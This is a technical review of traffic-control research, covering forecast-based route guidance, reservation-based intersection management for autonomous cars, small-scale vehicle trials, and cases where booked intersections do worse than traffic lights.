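*An Iterative Routing/Assignment Method for Anticipatory Real-Time Route Guidance* (Kaufman, Smith and Wunderlich, 1991) varied the share of cars that received forecasts. The guided drivers and traffic as a whole benefited at shares of up to 40% or more. Claes and Holvoet add that the other drivers gained too. The guided drivers' advantage shrank as their share grew, partly because the other drivers were gaining and partly because the guided drivers' trips were getting longer.

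In a later study using a 500-road model of Troy, Michigan, guided cars lost their whole advantage when they made up about half the traffic. At 80%, they took longer on average than unguided cars, which could not happen if they were following accurate forecasts of the fastest routes.

Wunderlich and colleagues traced this to the timing of the data. The simulation recorded a car's travel time when it left a road, but the routing software applied that time to cars just entering. If a car took 15 minutes to cross a long stretch of motorway, its recorded time would already be 15 minutes out of date.

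When the times were corrected, the loop never settled. The delay had helped it settle by leaving some cars on their old routes, so fewer changed in each round. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore corrected the times only partly, by a fraction δ, where 0 is no correction and 1 is full correction.

The test used two parallel six-mile roads, with more than 2,500 cars entering in half an hour, too many for either road alone. With half the cars guided, the loop settled for values of δ up to 0.7 and failed at 0.75. The average trip took 10.30 minutes at δ = 0.7, compared with 11.72 with no correction. Guidance based on current traffic gave 11.11 minutes, which was better than the uncorrected forecast. Better accuracy also took more computing, with 36 rounds at δ = 0.7 compared with 14 at δ = 0.

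The results varied with the share of guided cars. The times for unguided cars below follow from the other two averages.

| Guided share | Largest δ that settled | Guided cars (minutes) | Unguided cars (minutes) | All cars (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 6.68 | 15.87 | 14.95 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 9.02 | 12.25 | 11.28 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 10.30 | 10.30 | 10.30 |
| 80% | −0.20 | 10.46 | 9.81 | 10.33 |
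| 100% | 0.05 | 11.58 | – | 11.58 |

A negative δ means that the loop settled only when the program made the data even older. At an 80% share, a driver would have done better without the guidance. The gains at low shares are probably too large, because the simulation sent every unguided car down the same road, which Wunderlich and colleagues call a worst case. Real drivers would have spread out somewhat on their own.

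Much of the trouble comes from broadcasting one forecast to an unknown number of listeners, because all guided cars with the same position, destination and time take the same route. Cars did not have to send their routes to the centre, contrary to Claes and Holvoet's account, and Wunderlich and colleagues thought this would appeal to drivers who value privacy. US planners expected services that assign individual routes to eventually replace broadcasts, because such services could control how many cars took each road. Wunderlich and colleagues argued that partial correction could postpone or avoid that change.

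### How fresh do the data need to be?

*AoI-Guaranteed Dynamic Route Planning for Connected Vehicles* (Norouzi, Ansarifard and colleagues, 2026) treats the age of data as a radio problem. It measures the "age of information", the time since a car last had a radio channel for exchanging data. In a simulation of 40 cars on 24 roads with 16 intersections, a central base station chose the cars' routes and shared ten radio channels among them. The better of the two learning methods kept the average age below 50 milliseconds, and the cars had shorter trips than under a version that considered only travel time.

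The simulation assumes that estimates of a road's capacity get worse as the data age, so it partly builds in the benefit of fresh data. A delay of 50 milliseconds should hardly matter for choosing routes, since a car at the simulation's top speed of 10 metres per second moves only half a metre in that time. The lag Wunderlich and colleagues found lasts minutes, because a car cannot report its travel time on a road until it has finished the road. A faster radio link would not remove this lag, but declared intentions avoid it because cars send them before they arrive.

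### Do navigation apps concentrate traffic?

Navigation services already guide millions of drivers and may send too many of them down the same roads. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in three cities of different sizes. It used GPS data to estimate where people travel and took recommended routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In every city and for every service, the recommended routes concentrated on a smaller set of roads as more drivers used the service.

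The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic, they did so only while few drivers used them, and the benefit weakened, vanished or reversed as use increased. The Troy simulations showed a similar pattern for travel time. The emissions results are evidence of crowding but not of swinging, since traffic can concentrate on the same few roads all day.

Differences between drivers' forecasts may reduce crowding. *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2024) models forecasts that contain random errors, so drivers with the same destination can disagree about which route is shortest. In the two-route example, this disagreement could split the cars between the routes when both take about 25 minutes. Drivers who all follow one app would share its errors and be more likely to choose the same route.

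## How does an intersection grant a crossing slot?

A booking at a junction has to be binding, unlike a forecast, which drivers can ignore. The best-known system for granting such bookings is the tile-based design by Dresner and Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin. They introduced it in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004) and published a heavily corrected version in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). They compare it to a hotel, where a guest gives an arrival time and a length of stay, and the clerk accepts or refuses under rules the guest doesn't need to know.

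Most studies of intersection management settle conflicts by first come, first served (FCFS), according to a survey by Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*. *LIDSA* (2026) presents a design without bookings, but still describes FCFS as the basis of many other designs.

### The messages

The vehicle agent and the intersection manager exchange seven kinds of message in normal operation. An eighth, Emergency-Stop, is only for crashes.

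| Message | Sender | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | vehicle agent | Applies for a slot, giving arrival time, speed, lane and turn, and the car's size and its acceleration and steering limits |
| Change-Request | vehicle agent | Applies for a different slot; if the manager refuses, the car keeps the old one |
| Cancel | vehicle agent | Gives up the slot |
| Done | vehicle agent | Reports that the car has crossed |
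| Confirm | intersection manager | Grants a slot, with the permitted error in arrival time and the acceleration to use while crossing |
| Reject | intersection manager | Refuses, and tells the car whether it must stop before trying again |
| Acknowledge | intersection manager | Confirms receipt of a Cancel or Done |

*Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) gives the most important rules. A vehicle may enter the intersection only within the terms of its booking, and may hold only one booking at a time. The manager guarantees a safe crossing to any vehicle that keeps to those terms. A lost message therefore delays a car but does not cause a crash, because a car that hasn't received a Confirm message stays out.

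A Confirm can also contain a counter-offer, such as a later arrival time. The car is bound by the counter-offer unless it cancels.

The vehicle agent isn't told how the manager decides, so a city can change the manager's rules quickly and carmakers can write their own vehicle agents, as long as everyone uses the same messages. The manager can imitate a stop sign by rejecting every car that hasn't stopped, or a traffic light by confirming each car for the next green phase.

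### Booking tiles

Under FCFS, the manager simulates the car's requested path in small time steps over an n × n grid of tiles. It reserves the tiles and sends a Confirm only if no other car has reserved any of them for the time when this car would cover it.

Suppose two roads with one lane in each direction meet at an intersection 8 metres square, which the manager divides into four tiles, each 4 metres square. Cars are 4 metres long, drive on the right and travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The front of a car crosses a tile in 0.2 seconds and the rear clears it 0.2 seconds later, so each car holds each tile it crosses for 0.4 seconds. Times in the table are in seconds.

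| Request | Arrival | First tile | Second tile | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, northbound | 10.0 | south-east, 10.0–10.4 | north-east, 10.2–10.6 | Confirm |
| Car B, eastbound | 10.1 | south-west, 10.1–10.5 | south-east, 10.3–10.7 | Reject: A holds south-east until 10.4 |
| Car C, southbound | 10.1 | north-west, 10.1–10.5 | south-west, 10.3–10.7 | Confirm |
| Car B again | 10.2 | south-west, 10.2–10.6 | south-east, 10.4–10.8 | Reject: C holds south-west from 10.3 |
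| Car B again | 10.7 | south-west, 10.7–11.1 | south-east, 10.9–11.3 | Confirm |

The intersection rejects B's request because B would overlap with A on one tile for 0.1 seconds. B could have avoided the overlap by arriving 0.1 seconds later, but C has since booked the south-west tile, so B ends up 0.6 seconds late. Zhong and colleagues point out that first-come, first-served (FCFS) doesn't strictly keep the order in which cars apply. As B's case shows, a car whose request fails loses its place to any later car whose path is free.

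A finer grid lets more cars cross at once. If a single tile covered the whole intersection, A would block everyone else for 0.6 seconds, including C, whose path never touches A's. But the computing work grows with the square of n, the number of tiles along each side, so doubling n quadruples the work.

### Repairs to the first version

Dresner and Stone found several faults when they ran this rule in their simulator, and they added a rule to deal with each.

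The most serious fault arose because the 2004 version simplified crossings by requiring cars to hold a constant speed. A car that had braked because it couldn't get a slot then crossed slowly. At 5 metres per second, the cars in the example would take 2.4 seconds to clear the intersection instead of 0.6. The next car was then more likely to be rejected, brake and cross more slowly still. Gaps between cars let the system recover in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the intersection deadlocked, and cars booked tiles for so long that the bookings overflowed the computer's memory.

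In the 2008 version, the manager sets the car's acceleration. It first simulates a crossing in which the car accelerates as hard as it can up to its top speed. If that path conflicts with a booking, the manager tries a constant speed, and it rejects the request if that fails too. Cars that would arrive at about 10 metres per second or less can't have a constant-speed slot. At 3 metres per second squared, the acceleration that cars reached in the 2004 simulator, a car starting from a standstill would clear the example intersection in 2.8 seconds.

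The choice of grid could make the slowdown worse. With an odd number of tiles on each side, the inner lanes of opposite directions share the middle row, so cars that would pass each other safely compete for the same tiles. In 2004, Dresner and Stone measured the average delay on roads with two lanes in each direction. It was 0.109 seconds on a 2 × 2 grid, 0.131 on a 3 × 3 grid, 0.043 on a 4 × 4 grid and 0.071 on a 5 × 5 grid.

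A different problem arose in queues. The vehicle agent of a car near the back might predict that it would soon speed up, and book tiles that the car at the front needed. The front car couldn't move until the car behind gave up its slot, and by then another car behind might have booked the same tiles. The manager couldn't simply serve cars in order of position because cars don't report their positions. Dresner and Stone had it estimate each car's distance from the request:

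reservation distance = v × (t_arrival − t_now)

Here v is the speed at which the car would arrive. When the manager rejects a request, it stores that car's distance as a limit for the lane and rejects requests from any car in that lane with a greater distance. It removes the limit when it confirms a request.

Suppose the front car is standing at the line, so its distance is zero. A car 18 metres back is travelling at 6 metres per second. Its vehicle agent predicts it will arrive in 2 seconds at 12 metres per second, so its estimated distance is 24 metres. Once the manager has rejected the front car, it rejects the rear one without running a simulation. The estimate is 6 metres too high, but this helps, because only cars that plan to speed up are overestimated, and those cars cause the problem. The rule doesn't cancel slots that rear cars already hold, so the front car still has to wait for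 their vehicle agents to cancel them.

The estimate relies on cars reporting their arrival time and speed truthfully. Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no reason to misreport either, but this becomes less obvious once drivers look for ways to exploit the system.

Rejected cars also overloaded the manager. A vehicle agent could send a new request immediately, usually for almost the same slot, and each request could cost two simulations. The manager now ignores a rejected car for a short time:

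waiting time = min(0.5 seconds, (t_arrival − t_now) ÷ 2)

A car ten seconds from the intersection has to wait half a second before it requests a slot again, and a car 0.6 seconds away has to wait 0.3 seconds. A car stopped at the line can retry without waiting, so it has the best chance of getting a slot that has just come free.

Changes to the vehicle agent saved even more messages. It now assumes that it will arrive as early as possible until it has to cancel a booking, and after that it assumes that it is stuck at its present speed until the road ahead clears. In moderate traffic, this reduced the average from about 561 messages and 166 bookings per car to about 6 messages and one booking. (The table that reports these figures has its two row labels the wrong way round, but the text leaves no doubt about the direction.)

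### Safety margins

Real cars don't arrive exactly on time or keep exactly to the middle of the lane. A fixed margin around every car would be safe but wasteful. In the 2004 simulator, cars were 2 metres wide and lanes 3.5 metres, which leaves 1.5 metres between cars driving side by side. A 2-metre margin on every side would put those cars in conflict, even though their paths never meet.

Dresner and Stone instead have the manager keep each tile free for a short time before and after a car uses it. A margin of a tenth of a second protects 2 metres of road in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and half a metre at 5 metres per second. This adds no space at the car's sides, so they combine it with a small fixed margin.

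These margins don't protect cars that have just left the intersection. If a car turns right slowly and a faster car comes straight through into the same lane, both may cross without touching, but the faster car may then be unable to stop before hitting the slower one. Keeping every tile free for a full second would prevent this, but it would also rule out the close passes that make the system fast. In the example, car B would have to arrive at 11.2 seconds instead of 10.2, even without car C.

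The manager therefore applies the longer gap only to edge tiles (tiles along the border of the intersection). This works only if the grid is fine enough. In the example, all four tiles are edge tiles. In the 24 × 24 grid that Dresner and Stone used in their main tests, only 92 of the 576 tiles, or 16%, are edge tiles.

### Keeping the lights for human drivers

Pure FCFS has no way to admit a human driver, who can't send a Request or hit a slot a few tenths of a second long. Dresner and Stone solved this in 2007 with a version called FCFS-Light, which keeps the traffic lights. Human drivers obey them as usual. When an autonomous car requests a slot, the manager checks what colour its light will be when it arrives:

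- On green, it confirms the request.
- On yellow, in the 2008 version, it rejects the request.
- On red, it runs the FCFS simulation and confirms the request if the path is free.

An autonomous car can drive through a red light if it has a booking. To protect people following the lights, the intersection manager treats every tile that a car could use from a green or yellow lane as taken, whether or not a car is there, because it assumes a human-driven car wherever one could be.

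How much this helps autonomous cars depends on the pattern of the lights, and Dresner and Stone tested two. In the All-Lanes pattern, all the lanes from one direction get a green light together, as at many ordinary junctions. This puts so many tiles off limits that an autonomous car facing a red light can only turn right. In the Single-Lane pattern, only one lane at a time gets a green light, which leaves most of the intersection free for bookings but makes human drivers wait for every other lane to have its turn.

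A formula from the 2004 paper gives a rough idea of the cost to human drivers. If a light is green for a fraction α of a cycle lasting P seconds, a car misses the green with probability 1 − α and then waits, on average, for half of the red period. The average delay is therefore at least

½ × (1 − α)² × P

At an intersection with three lanes from each of four directions, a driver gets a green light for a quarter of the cycle under All-Lanes and a twelfth under Single-Lane, ignoring yellow. With a 60-second cycle, the average wait is at least 17 seconds under All-Lanes and 25 under Single-Lane.

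The manager can switch from one pattern to the other without clearing the intersection. It finds the latest time booked under the old pattern, then uses the new pattern for requests to cross after that time.

### How much time did bookings save?

The 2004 paper reported that bookings performed 200 to 300 times better than traffic lights. It compared bookings with a light on a 20-second cycle, on roads with one to six lanes in each direction. Cars lost an average of 5.4 to 5.8 seconds at the light and 0.016 to 0.031 seconds with bookings. The longest delay was about 15.5 seconds at the light and under 2 seconds with bookings.

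But traffic was very light, at about one car every five seconds across the whole junction. A fixed-cycle traffic light stops many of those cars when there is no cross traffic, so almost any system that let them through would have done far better.

On roads with one lane in each direction and no turning, Dresner and Stone compared bookings with traffic lights that ran on cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. At the highest traffic level, cars arrived faster than any of the lights could let them through, while bookings on a 2 × 2 grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. Bookings that treated the whole intersection as a single tile worked in light traffic but broke down at about two thirds of the highest level.

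They then tested the repaired version on roads with three lanes in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and one car in ten turning. Traffic ranged up to about 2.5 vehicles per second. As a benchmark, they let cars drive through each other, so the only delay came from slowing down to turn. The average delay with FCFS reached 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic, and it was never more than one second above the benchmark. An imitation stop sign, which let each car go as soon as its path was free, added about 3 seconds of delay in light traffic and much more in heavy traffic.

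Letting cars turn from any lane made delays slightly worse. A left turn from the right-hand lane covers more tiles, including busier ones.

The traffic lights in these tests ran on fixed cycles. Dresner and Stone mention SCOOT, a system that adjusts signals to current traffic and reduces delays by about 20% on average compared with fixed timings. That reduction would not have closed the gap with FCFS in these tests. But FCFS may not always do better, because, as Zhong and colleagues note, a single car from a side street can break up a column of cars on the main road.

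With human drivers in the traffic, the savings were much smaller. Each test of FCFS-Light simulated an hour of traffic.

| Human drivers | Lights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All-Lanes | Same as an ordinary traffic light |
| 50% | All-Lanes | Slightly shorter average delay; autonomous cars wait a little less than human drivers, who do no worse than at an ordinary light |
| 10% | All-Lanes | Slightly shorter again |
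| 5% | Single-Lane | Much shorter average delay; human drivers wait longer than at an ordinary light in light traffic, but less in heavy traffic |
| 1% | Single-Lane | Shorter again |
| None | All red | Close to the benchmark |

Dresner and Stone conclude that nobody would have reason to oppose the system in its early years, because human drivers lose nothing while they are in the majority. The same results suggest that few people would have much reason to pay for it then. Delays fall sharply only when at most about one driver in twenty is human, and the remaining human drivers on quiet roads then wait longer. The tests put left-turning, right-turning and straight-ahead traffic in separate lanes. On a road where these share a lane, a human driver waiting at a red light would hold up the autonomous cars behind.

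Stone later drew a similar conclusion with Sharon in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (2017), which reports that the system offers little or no improvement over traffic signals when fewer than 90% of vehicles are autonomous. Their replacement protocol reduced delays for autonomous vehicles even when these made up 1% of traffic. The intersection must be able to detect approaching vehicles, so the manager presumably no longer has to assume that an empty lane contains a human driver.

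Ambulances are easier to accommodate. In a version called FCFS-Emerg, when an emergency vehicle approaches, the manager grants slots only to vehicles in its lane, so the ordinary cars ahead of it can cross and clear its path. With one vehicle in a thousand on an emergency call, emergency vehicles had shorter delays than other traffic at every traffic level.

### Tests with small cars

All of these results come from simulations, but experiments with real vehicles go back further. Dresner and Stone describe a 2003 system by Kolodko and Vlacic that resembled a one-tile FCFS. It ran first on robots about 30 centimetres across and then on vehicles that carried two people at up to 30 km/h. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent field trials have typically involved two or three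 vehicles and a single crossing. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) explains that full-size fleets are expensive and dangerous to test, so researchers use small-scale cars as a step between simulation and full-size trials.

Farina and colleagues ran four cars at one-tenth scale around a figure-eight track 11 metres long and 8 metres wide. The crossing in the middle had four square conflict zones, which work like tiles. When a car came within 2 metres of the crossing, it sent its planned path and speed to a laptop. The laptop took the cars in order of arrival and told each one when it could enter and leave each zone. If these times didn't fit the car's plan, it sent a revised plan.

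This avoids some of the guesswork in the original FCFS, where a rejected car may have to try one arrival time after another. The laptop can only move a slot later, so the exchange has to end. At the top speed of 1 metre per second, the car had about 2 seconds to finish the exchange.

The four cars ran for more than an hour without a collision, until their batteries ran out. Two always went straight, one always turned right and one always turned left. If any car failed to get a slot in time, all four stopped. This happened rarely, usually because a battery was running low. Under the design, cars would instead follow ordinary right-of-way rules, but the test did not include this. The test shows that the booking system can run on real hardware, but not how much time it would save, because there was no traffic light for comparison.

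Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, built a model intersection at one-fifteenth scale with a laser scanner on a pole. The roadside computer sent each car a target speed ten times a second instead of granting it a slot. It gave priority to cars in the order they entered, and slowed a later car until its predicted path no longer conflicted with an earlier car's. Five automated cars crossed without colliding.

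They then replaced one of the five automated cars with a human-driven car that sent no messages. The scanner located it, and the computer gave it priority. For the first few seconds, the computer couldn't determine whether the car would go straight or turn left, so it kept both paths clear and all four automated cars stopped. The same caution makes FCFS-Light slow, but here it applies only when a human driver is present.

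The computer needed 32 milliseconds per cycle on average, well within the 100 available. Detecting cars took almost all of that time, and deciding which should yield took a fraction of a millisecond. These timings are useful because Zhong and colleagues found no study that had set a time limit for planning, but they cover only five cars, and checking for conflicts takes longer as more arrive.

Neither experiment had enough cars to form the long queues in which the first version of FCFS broke down. The speeds were also low, equivalent at full scale to about 36 km/h in the Italian test and 27 km/h in the Korean one, compared with 90 km/h in the 2008 simulations. Neither test included pedestrians or cyclists. The Korean cars located themselves with a motion-capture system, which city streets don't have, and communicated over ordinary Wi-Fi. Bae and colleagues left the effects of delayed and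 lost messages for later work.

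## When do booked intersections do worse than traffic lights?

Bookings easily beat fixed-cycle lights in Dresner and Stone's tests, but those tests used a single intersection between roads of equal size. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) presents five cases where traffic lights do better. Three are theoretical examples, and two come from planning data from Austin, Texas. All five assume that every car is automated.

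All five cases use first come, first served (FCFS). An intersection manager can always match a given traffic light by imitating it, so the worse results come from the order in which FCFS serves the cars.

### A main road meets a side street

A three-lane arterial (a main road for through traffic) can carry 3,600 cars an hour, and the one-lane local road that crosses it can carry 1,200. In six seconds, the intersection can let through six arterial cars, two local cars, or a mix such as three arterial cars and one local car. Each local car therefore uses as much of the intersection's capacity as three arterial cars.

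In each of the first two six-second steps, six cars arrive on the arterial and two on the local road, which is twice what the intersection can handle. After that, no more cars arrive. A sensibly timed light serves the arterial first. FCFS gives priority to the cars that have waited longest, so it alternates between the two roads.

| Step | Arrivals | Light passes | Delay to those cars | FCFS passes | Delay to those cars |
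|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 arterial, 2 local | 6 arterial | 0 | 3 arterial, 1 local | 0 |
| 2 | 6 arterial, 2 local | 6 arterial | 0 | 3 arterial, 1 local | 4 × 6 s = 24 s |
| 3 | none | 2 local | 2 × 12 s = 24 s | 3 arterial, 1 local | 4 × 6 s = 24 s |
| 4 | none | 2 local | 2 × 12 s = 24 s | 3 arterial, 1 local | 4 × 12 s = 48 s |
| Total | | | 48 s | | 96 s |

FCFS halves the delay on the local road, from 48 seconds to 24, but adds 72 seconds on the arterial. These totals leave out the time stopped cars need to get moving again, which would add more delay under FCFS because it stops more cars. They also leave out the time lost whenever a real light changes.

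### An early request breaks up a platoon

Engineers often time the lights along a main road so that a platoon, a group of cars travelling together, reaches each one on green. FCFS can undo this coordination. In the second example, a platoon of six cars sets off along a main road at time 0, crosses one intersection after 12 seconds and reaches another after 24. Two cars set off along a side road at 6 seconds and reach the second intersection when the platoon does. The intersection has room for only one of the two groups in that step.

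The side-road cars can book at 6 seconds because nothing is between them and the intersection. The platoon can book only at 12 seconds, after it has crossed the first intersection, and by then the slot is taken. All six platoon cars wait 6 seconds, a total of 36 seconds. With coordinated lights, the two side-road cars wait instead, for a total of 12 seconds.

The platoon could avoid this by booking earlier, but a pedestrian might hold it up at the first intersection, and its cars might still change route. The manager could help in this case by waiting until cars were close before deciding, but cars stuck behind others might still make their requests too late. The manager could also withdraw a slot it had already granted, but Levin and colleagues warn that a selfishly programmed car might ignore the withdrawal, which would be dangerous. Auctions for priority don't solve the problem if they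 consider only the requests already made.

Levin and colleagues suggest that the manager should anticipate requests, which could be possible if cars declared their intentions. If the platoon's cars had announced their whole route, the second manager would have had that information before the side-road cars set off.

### A shorter wait creates an endless queue

The third example adds route choice. Every hour, 1,800 cars travel along a shared road to a fork, where they choose between an arterial and a local road. The two roads meet again at an intersection, and a second shared road leads from there to the destination.

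| Road | Time when clear (seconds) | Capacity (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared road before the fork | 30 | 2,400 |
| Arterial | 80 | 2,400 |
| Local road | 60 | 1,200 |
| Shared road after the intersection | 30 | 2,400 |

At first, a traffic light at the intersection gives the arterial 60 seconds of green and the local road 10. Cars on the local road wait nearly 30 seconds on average, so that route takes almost 150 seconds, compared with 140 by the arterial. (Levin and colleagues give 170 seconds for the local route, which doesn't match their road times, but the arterial is faster with either figure.) Everyone takes the arterial, which has enough capacity.

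When first-come, first-served (FCFS) booking replaces the traffic light, the wait almost disappears and the local route takes little more than 120 seconds. All 1,800 drivers an hour now choose it, but the local road can carry only 1,200, so a queue grows by 600 cars every hour. After one hour, a driver joining the queue waits half an hour.

In the two-route example, crowding on Route A eventually pushed drivers onto Route B. Here the queue forms before the fork, so drivers wait in it whichever road they take. When they reach the fork, the local road is still 20 seconds faster.

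This is related to the Braess paradox. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose 2,000 cars can travel through either Northgate or Southgate. The road to Northgate is narrow and takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it. The road onward is wide and always takes 25 minutes. On the Southgate route, the wide road comes first and the narrow one second. The cars split evenly, with 1,000 on each route, so everyone needs 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

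Then a one-minute link opens from Northgate to Southgate. From Northgate, the link and the second narrow road take at most 21 minutes, compared with 25 on the wide road, so every driver uses the link. Each narrow road now carries all 2,000 cars, and the trip takes 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 minutes. Either old route would now take 45 minutes, so nobody gains by switching back.

Removing a wait at an intersection can have the same effect as opening the link. To prevent the endless queue, the manager would have to delay or charge cars from the local road even when nobody is waiting on the arterial. Most booking rules are instead designed to fill every gap.

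### Lights and bookings in Austin

Levin and colleagues then simulated three parts of Austin's road network at several levels of demand, shown here as percentages of forecast traffic.

| Network | Demand | Existing control (minutes per trip) | FCFS bookings (minutes per trip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th Street | 85% | 17.60 | 19.77 |
| Lamar and 38th Street | 100% | 26.38 | 32.46 |
| Interstate 35 | 50% | 3.83 | 5.64 |
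| Interstate 35 | 70% | 5.39 | 15.56 |
| Downtown | 70% | 10.05 | 4.18 |
| Downtown | 100% | 15.46 | 7.51 |

Lamar and 38th Street are arterials with five signalised intersections close together. The worst delays with bookings were along Lamar, where cars from side streets probably held up the main flow, as in the first example. Bookings probably also disrupted the coordinated lights on 38th Street.

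Interstate 35 has no lights, so Levin and colleagues compared bookings at its ramps with ordinary merging. Most of the extra delay fell on cars entering the freeway, whereas on Lamar it fell on the main road. They aren't sure why, but suggest that the front car in each of the freeway's three lanes can send a request, while a ramp has only one front car.

Downtown, bookings halved travel times across 546 intersections. Most crossing streets there are similar in size, so a car from one street doesn't block three from the other. Drivers can also take parallel streets to avoid a busy intersection. But the reduction in travel time shrank from 58% to 51% as demand rose from 70% to 100%, because busier intersections leave fewer gaps for bookings to fill.

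Levin (2017), in *Modeling and Optimizing Network Infrastructure for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave automated cars shorter following distances with both traffic lights and bookings. Downtown, the shorter distances alone cut the average trip with lights from 17.23 minutes to 8.43, and bookings cut it further to 3.80. On Congress Avenue, where the 25 lights were not coordinated, the average trip at 75% of demand took 1.91 minutes with bookings and 2.42 with lights, but at 100% it took 8.05 minutes with bookings and 3.75 with lights.

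At Lamar and 38th Street, trips were faster with bookings than with traffic lights at half the forecast demand, but at full demand they took 31.98 minutes with bookings and 1.94 minutes with lights. That gap is suspiciously large, because the shorter distances between vehicles should nearly double an intersection's capacity, yet the trip with bookings was hardly faster than the 32.46 minutes in the earlier study.

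Bookings can do worse than traffic lights even at a symmetric intersection. *Simulation Comparisons of Vehicle-based and Phase-based Traffic Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a single symmetric intersection, using the same automated cars with lights and with bookings. Cars approaching a light adjusted their speed to arrive on green without stopping. With first-come, first-served (FCFS) bookings, the average delay rose from 8.2 seconds with 2.0 cars arriving per second to 118.9 seconds with 2.1. With lights, it was 14.1 seconds even with 4.0 cars per second.

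Yang and colleagues point out that two cars on crossing paths need a larger gap between them than two cars in the same lane. FCFS switches between directions constantly, so it needs more of these larger gaps. The comparison somewhat favored the lights, because Yang and colleagues tried many cycle lengths for each traffic pattern and kept the best one. But the lights also handled more traffic than FCFS when the arrival rate changed every two minutes.

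### Serving platoons

An intersection manager that serves cars in groups switches direction less often. In Bashiri, Jafarzadeh and Fleming's *PAIM* (2018), the leader of a platoon of up to five cars requests one slot for the whole group, which also reduces the number of messages. The manager considers only the first platoon in each lane. With four lanes, there are at most 75 schedules, including those in which platoons on compatible paths cross together, so the manager can check them all whenever a platoon arrives or leaves.

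Bashiri and colleagues tested two scheduling methods at one intersection with equal traffic from all four directions. The average delay was 43.3 seconds with a fixed-cycle light and 22.7 seconds when the intersection manager minimised total delay. When the manager instead tried to make waits more equal by giving more weight to platoons further back in the order, the average delay fell to 6.6 seconds.

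Oddly, the rule aimed only at reducing total delay produced more of it. This is probably because the manager considers only the first platoon in each lane, so the best schedule for the next few seconds may be a poor one for the whole hour. The test also excluded the situations in which FCFS performs poorly, because it used a single intersection with roads of equal size.

### Optimising the order

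A manager can also collect requests from many cars and compute the best order for all of them. Yang and colleagues tested a method that does this by minimising the sum of the times at which cars leave the intersection. The program has to set which car goes first in every pair whose paths cross. Twelve cars spread evenly over the four-way intersection form 40 such pairs. The method can plan for only about 30 cars in real time, so the manager plans for those within a certain distance and updates the plan as cars approach.

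At the symmetric intersection, the optimised order handled about 3.3 cars per second, compared with 2.0 under first-come, first-served. Lights were better above that level. At T-junctions, where fewer paths cross, the optimised order had the shortest delays at every level of traffic.

These results depend on how close automated cars can safely get to each other. The first tests assumed a gap of 1 metre. With a 4-metre gap, traffic lights began to outperform the optimised order at 1.7 cars per second, and with an 8-metre gap, they did so at 1.0 car per second. Early automated cars will probably need the larger gaps, so cities that convert busy intersections early may gain little.

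Faster computation would let a manager plan for more cars. Akbari and Thunberg (2025), in *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations*, treat the positions of N cars along their paths as a point in N-dimensional space. Possible collisions are obstacles in this space, and the plan is a short path around them. Searching the whole space takes too long, so they solve N − 1 two-dimensional problems. The quality of the plan depends on the order in which they combine the cars, and in one version of the method, ten cars can be combined in about 1.8 million orders. In their numerical tests, the method found better plans in less time than a standard optimiser.

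### Weighing the queues

Pressure-based rules need less computation because they compare queues instead of searching through possible orders. Levin adapted one called backpressure, which engineers developed for sending data through wireless networks. It gives each waiting car a weight:

weight = (queue before the intersection − queue on the road beyond it) × capacity

The capacity is that of the smaller of the two roads. The manager looks for the set of compatible crossings with the largest total weight. In the first example, with clear roads beyond the intersection, each arterial car starts with a weight of 6 × 3,600 = 21,600, and each local car with 2 × 1,200 = 2,400. The arterial cars go first, and the total delay is 48 seconds, the same as with the light.

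Another rule, P0, multiplies a road's capacity by the current delay on it. The transport researcher Michael Smith designed it around 1980 for networks in which drivers choose their own routes. Levin compared both rules on the downtown Austin network, again in minutes per trip:

| Demand | Lights | FCFS | P0 | Backpressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11.67 | 5.84 | 5.46 | 5.42 |
| 100% | 16.20 | 8.91 | 8.01 | 7.46 |

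Backpressure performed best at all four levels of demand that Levin tested, and its lead over FCFS grew with traffic. At full demand it beat FCFS by 1.45 minutes, but that is barely more than the 1.40-minute difference between two runs of FCFS. The FCFS figure rose from 7.51 minutes in the earlier study to 8.91 in this one, for which Levin regenerated the individual trips.

Levin thinks P0 did slightly worse because the simulation can measure the delay on a road only after cars have left it. Backpressure uses the current queues, which are available at once. The same lag in measuring delay made forecasts out of date in Wunderlich and colleagues' simulations.

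### When drivers choose their own routes

In data networks, backpressure has been proven to keep queues limited whenever any rule could. Researchers have extended the proof to road traffic, but they assumed that a fixed share of cars turns each way at each intersection. Drivers who choose the fastest route change those shares.

The endless queue shows why the guarantee fails. Both roads leading into the intersection are almost clear because the queue forms before the fork. A manager that compares queues at the intersection therefore has no reason to hold back cars from the local road, and letting them through keeps that road attractive to drivers. A manager at the fork can't help either, since it can only choose which car moves next and every driver wants the local road. The network could carry all the traffic, but no rule that relies only on local queues will achieve this. Levin adds that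 the proof for data networks also doesn't allow for queues being limited by the length of the road, or for a car waiting to turn left, which can block others behind it.

A planner with a view of the whole network could set the delays in advance. Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, propose changing the time recorded on each request. To discourage a route, the planner has the managers along it treat requests from cars on that route as if they had come later. Each manager can otherwise keep its usual rule, such as FCFS.

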